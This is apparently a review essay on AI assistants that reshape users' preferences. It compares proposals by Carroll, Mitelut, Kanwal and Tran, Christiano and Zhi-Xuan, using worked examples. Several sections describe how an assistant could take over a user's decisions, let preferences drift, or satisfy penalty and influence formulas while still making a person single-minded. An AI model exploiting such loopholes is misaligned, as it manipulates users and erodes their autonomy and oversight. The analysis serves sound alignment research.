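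The model cannot directly represent a person's view of being changed. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score the transition from one set of preferences to another. If the user gave the change a score of −10, takeover would earn 17 points by the preferences held at each step, compared with 20 without takeover. But the penalty applies only once, while the changed user's higher scores continue. Over fourteen steps, takeover would earn 29 points, compared with 28 without it. A finite penalty of this kind only postpones the takeover unless the designer also limits how long the assistant can benefit from it.

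### No worse than doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that avoids choosing between different versions of the user. A policy is acceptable only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the user could come to have. The system then chooses an acceptable policy that it cannot improve according to some of these preferences without making it worse according to others.

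In the ten-step example, inaction means leaving every decision to the user. The changed user would score takeover 30 and inaction 10, but the original user would score takeover 0 and inaction 20, so the rule blocks takeover. It also blocks partial takeover, because each step the system takes over lowers the original user's score by 2 points.

The rule also blocks harmless help. Suppose the assistant could list the pros and cons before each decision and leave the choice to the user. The original user would score each of these steps 2.5. The changed user, who finds deciding a nuisance, would score each one 0.9, slightly less than the 1 they give to deciding without a list. Over ten steps, the original user prefers the lists to inaction by 25 to 20, but the changed user prefers inaction by 10 to 9. The assistant therefore may not offer the lists, even though the user's preferences would change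 only if the assistant took over the decisions.

This gets worse as the assistant gains more power to change people, because each additional kind of person the user could become is another who might object. Inaction always satisfies the rule, and Kanwal and Tran expect it to be the usual recommendation in practice. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction may be the only acceptable policy in many domains, and suggest that this could be a reason to reconsider building the system. That advice is sensible for an assistant that would take over people's lives, but much less sensible for one that offers lists.

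### Learning the wish for control as an ordinary value

The simplest way to handle an agency preference is to learn it from the person along with their other preferences. This allows for differences between people, since some would happily hand over their decisions. The approach fails when the system can change the preferences it learns. In the ten-step example, the assistant had learned the user's wish for independence perfectly and still did better by removing it.

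An AI can also change a person's preferences without planning to. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, simulated a person choosing 10,000 times among four options with the same long-run payoff. Random influences shifted how much the person valued each option, but the person generally kept choosing all four. They then added an AI that recommended the option it estimated the person valued most, and each recommendation made the person value that option slightly more. This nudge was only one two-hundredth the size of the random influences, but the person ended up almost always choosing the same option. The effect was smaller, but still occurred, when the AI relied on the person's original values.

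The simulated AI was truthful and had no aims of its own. But Mitelut and colleagues assumed that recommendations change what people value, so the simulation is evidence of how small biases could accumulate, but not of how strongly real assistants influence people. If Sally's assistant mentioned philosophy slightly more often because she had recently talked about it, her concern for charity might fade without anyone intending it.

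### Protecting agency with a fixed constraint

Mitelut and colleagues conclude that designers should separate the preservation of long-term agency from whatever else a system optimises. They define agency by the goals open to a person, counting only goals that promote well-being. Each goal has a value that reflects its usefulness and the person's ability to achieve it. The system chooses the action with the highest total of expected human approval and future agency. If an action reduces a goal's value, they multiply that value by a penalty factor to stop gains in other goals from offsetting the loss.

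Suppose someone has three goals worth 4 each, and an action would raise the first to 10 and cut the second to 1. Without a penalty, the agency total rises from 12 to 15. With a penalty factor of −5 applied to the second goal's remaining value, that goal contributes −5 and the total falls to 9, so the action scores worse than leaving things alone. But if the action destroyed the second goal, its remaining value would be 0, and so would the penalty. The total would then be 14, so eliminating the goal would score better than leaving things alone. Basing the penalty on the amount lost would correct this.

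The formula is a weighted penalty, which a large enough benefit can outweigh unless the penalty is extreme. In another simulation, Mitelut and colleagues imposed a hard limit on how far the AI could shift the value of any option, and the person kept more of their options. They call this result trivial, since the limit directly prevents the loss of options.

A hard limit is the most stable protection against influence because it doesn't weaken when the person's preferences change. But someone has to decide what it protects. Mitelut and colleagues suggest starting with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, because calculating effects on everyone's future agency would be intractable. The declaration protects freedom of opinion, but it isn't obvious that it would stop an assistant from persuading Sally to settle on one career. A limit on the loss of goals might protect her two ambitions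 but allow the assistant to rank them for her.

A fixed constraint also applies to people who don't want it. In Freundt and colleagues' experiment, some people were willing to pay to have a stranger choose for them. A constraint that required such people to keep making their own decisions would override a preference about their own agency.

### Using empowerment as a proxy

Another approach avoids preferences and measures how much difference a person's actions make. Researchers call this empowerment and define it as the amount of information that a person's actions carry about later states of the world. Someone facing four doors to different rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If an assistant rearranges the building so that every door leads to the same room, the person has no empowerment, however much they like the room.

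The original measure assumes that the person acts in whatever way makes their actions most informative. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "effective empowerment", which depends on how the person actually behaves.

The choice of measure matters for someone who is torn. Suppose Sally can choose either career and her choice determines her future. By the original measure, she has 1 bit of empowerment whether or not she has made up her mind. Her effective empowerment is 1 bit if she is equally likely to choose either career, but 0 if she is certain to choose philosophy, because her choice then carries no information. Neither measure takes account of what she wants, so an assistant that maximised the original measure would be indifferent to whether she was torn, while one that maximised effective empowerment could have a reason to keep her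 undecided even if she was desperate to decide.

A person can also keep the power to act while losing control of their values. Sharma and colleagues discuss a user who can still submit a public comment that reflects their values but is nevertheless disempowered. They worry, among other things, that a conversation with an assistant could push someone, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above environmental protection, or the reverse. A measure of what the user can do would not detect this.

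Increasing one person's empowerment may also reduce another's. Yang and colleagues trained assistants to help a user in simulated grids, where the assistant could move boxes that blocked people's way. Compared with an assistant that followed a reference policy, such as acting at random, the trained assistants reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending on the conditions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes maximising a fair aggregate of people's power, across the population and over time. This could stop an assistant from favouring its user in ways that harm everyone else, but each person's power would still be a poor guide to whether they had been changed against their wishes.

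### Relying on the wish to stay in control now

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that an AI could remain under human control by acting on its user's present, short-term preferences. Most people want an AI to keep them informed, accept correction and let them switch it off. An AI that served these wishes would be corrigible, meaning that it permits people to correct it. Christiano also argues that corrigibility could be self-reinforcing, because a user who wants to stay in control would want the AI to help find and fix its faults.

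This approach works in the original ten-step example. At the first step the user prefers to decide, so the assistant lets them, and their preferences stay the same at every later step. The approach works less well when preferences change gradually. Suppose the user always scores their own decisions 2, while their score for the assistant's decisions starts at 0 and rises by 0.3 each time it makes a helpful suggestion. After seven suggestions that score is 2.1, so at the eighth step the user wants the assistant to decide. The assistant has followed the user's current wishes at every step, but its suggestions have changed the preference that would have made them object.

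An assistant could warn the user about the drift, and someone who cared about staying in control would presumably want it to. Someone who had never thought about this might have no such wish for the assistant to act on. Control over an AI is also different from control over one's own values. Sally might be able to correct her assistant and switch it off at any time, and still find after a year of conversations that she no longer cares about charity.

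### The five constraints of Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran combine several of these ideas in a framework called Constructive Alignment. They treat a person's preferences as layered, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, subject to five constraints.

- **Inner coherence** limits the total conflict between the person's layers of preference over time.
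- **Reflective endorsement** limits how dissatisfied the person is with the course of events, judged by their preferences at the end.
- **Bounded influence** limits how far the person's preferences move from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity** requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences are not expected to grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty** favours keeping the person's options open when the system is unsure what they want.

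Kanwal and Tran call these constraints "meta-preferences", but the designer imposes them, and the person may not have such preferences. The distinction matters most for inner coherence, because a person may prefer to keep the conflict that this constraint limits.

At each moment, a quantity *D* measures how much the layers disagree. The system adds up *D* over time, optionally giving later moments less weight, and the total must not exceed a tolerance ε. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of *D* open, but suggest options including the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

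Suppose Sally's sense of identity favours philosophy over charity work by 90% to 10%, and her values favour charity work by the same margin. The divergence between these two layers is about 0.53 bits, which adds up to 5.3 bits over ten equally weighted steps. If the tolerance is 3 bits, an assistant breaks the constraint even if it doesn't change Sally at all.

To comply, the system would have to bring the average down to 0.3 bits, even though Sally wants to keep the conflict. It could, for instance, move both layers from 90–10 to about 81–19. Alternatively, because *D* depends on the situation, it could keep her away from situations where the two layers recommend different things, perhaps by never mentioning a job that would make her choose.

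This may not be what Kanwal and Tran intend. They describe the tolerance as the amount of disagreement a system may "induce", which suggests that conflict Sally already had shouldn't count. A formula that counted only conflict above the baseline would fit that description and let the assistant leave her alone. They also want systems to help people align their practical goals with their deeper commitments. That would suit someone whose long hours at work are harming the family they work to support, but Sally is torn between two deep commitments.

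### Whether bounded influence protects the conflict

Bounded influence with a limit of 3 at any one time would forbid the takeover in the ten-step example, because takeover moves the user's two scores by 1 and 3 from the no-intervention baseline, a total distance of 4. The limit would also eventually catch slow drift, because the formula measures the person's distance from the baseline at each step, not from their own state one step earlier.

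For Sally, the result depends on numbers the designer chooses. Moving each of her layers by 9 percentage points produces a distance of 0.18, or 1.8 if the shift lasts ten steps. If the total influence budget is 2, the assistant can reduce her conflict enough to satisfy inner coherence. If the budget is 1, it can't do so by changing her preferences, and if it also can't steer her away from difficult choices, no policy satisfies both constraints. Kanwal and Tran don't specify which constraint to relax.

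The constraint's effect also depends on the baseline, which they suggest might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in others. If the baseline is a careers adviser who would talk Sally into choosing philosophy, leaving her torn departs from it, so the constraint favours making her more settled.

A different problem arises if Sally is divided within each layer, with her identity and her values both giving equal weight to philosophy and charity. The layers agree, so *D* is zero and inner coherence gives the assistant no reason to change her. But bounded influence may not stop the assistant from changing her, because the formula compares her average preferences across possible futures. If the assistant makes her devoted to philosophy in half of these futures and to charity in the other half, her average preferences remain evenly split. The measured influence is zero even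 though she becomes single-minded in every future, much as the person in the hundred-year case does after meeting either philosopher.

She would probably endorse the result afterwards, and the assistant could achieve it without telling her anything false, so this policy could satisfy all four constraints that have formulas. The only constraint that might forbid it is empowerment under uncertainty, for which Kanwal and Tran give no formula. Measuring the distance in each possible future before taking the average would rule the policy out.

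They present the framework as a starting point and describe the measures, tolerances and baseline as open research questions. They also warn that limiting change can be wrong when a person's existing preferences result from addiction or discrimination. Letting each person set their own tolerance for conflict would protect Sally better than using one tolerance for everybody, but the assistant would then have to avoid influencing that setting.

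### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that these difficulties come partly from aiming at preferences at all. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values. A person evaluates the options by several standards, such as honesty or beauty, weighs those standards against each other as far as possible, and then decides. A preference records the decision but not the reasons for it, so a system that learns only that someone refused to be made consistent cannot tell what might change their mind.

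They accept that a system could aim at informed preferences if people's preferences changed only through learning. But preferences also change through drift, deliberate commitment and transformative experience, and the later preferences may be no better informed than the earlier ones. The changed user in the ten-step example might know exactly as much as the original user, so adding information would not show which of them the system should serve.

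Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the idea that a rational agent must have complete preferences, and they see a danger in building systems that have them. Such a system might steer people into the careers it ranks highest, although those people have not ranked the careers.

Instead, they propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. In their view, a good assistant recognises that some options may not be comparable, helps the person make an informed choice, and takes no position on which option is best. It also lets the person's values develop without manipulating them. They argue that training from human feedback already partly works this way, because raters usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

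An assistant that met this ideal would give Sally information about both careers and otherwise leave her conflict alone. It would also have less incentive to change her preferences, since its standard of good conduct would not depend on what she came to want.

A defender of preferences could reply that the theory can already handle these cases by correcting people's preferences for bias and ignorance and including their meta-preferences about how they want to change. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) answer that these corrections rely on judgements from outside the theory, such as what counts as full information or which conditions distort a choice. They would rather represent values and the reasons behind them explicitly, so that a system can distinguish a change someone would endorse on reflection from drift caused by outside pressure. But that distinction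 also requires a judgement about which kinds of reflection to trust, and they describe their alternative as "still mostly theoretical".

Another reply is that agreed standards also depend on preferences, because people bring their preferences to the negotiation. If most users like decisive assistants, they may agree on a standard that gives little protection to someone who wants to stay torn. An assistant can't change a society's standards by influencing only Sally, but a widely used assistant might influence enough people to change them. Carroll and colleagues note that their model could also represent a group's changing preferences.

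Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want an assistant to allow acceptable value change and avoid manipulation, but they concede that it isn't obvious how to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. Suppose Sally has used an assistant for a year and now asks it to choose her career. Respecting her autonomy could mean doing as she asks, or first finding out whether using the assistant is the reason she no longer wants to choose.
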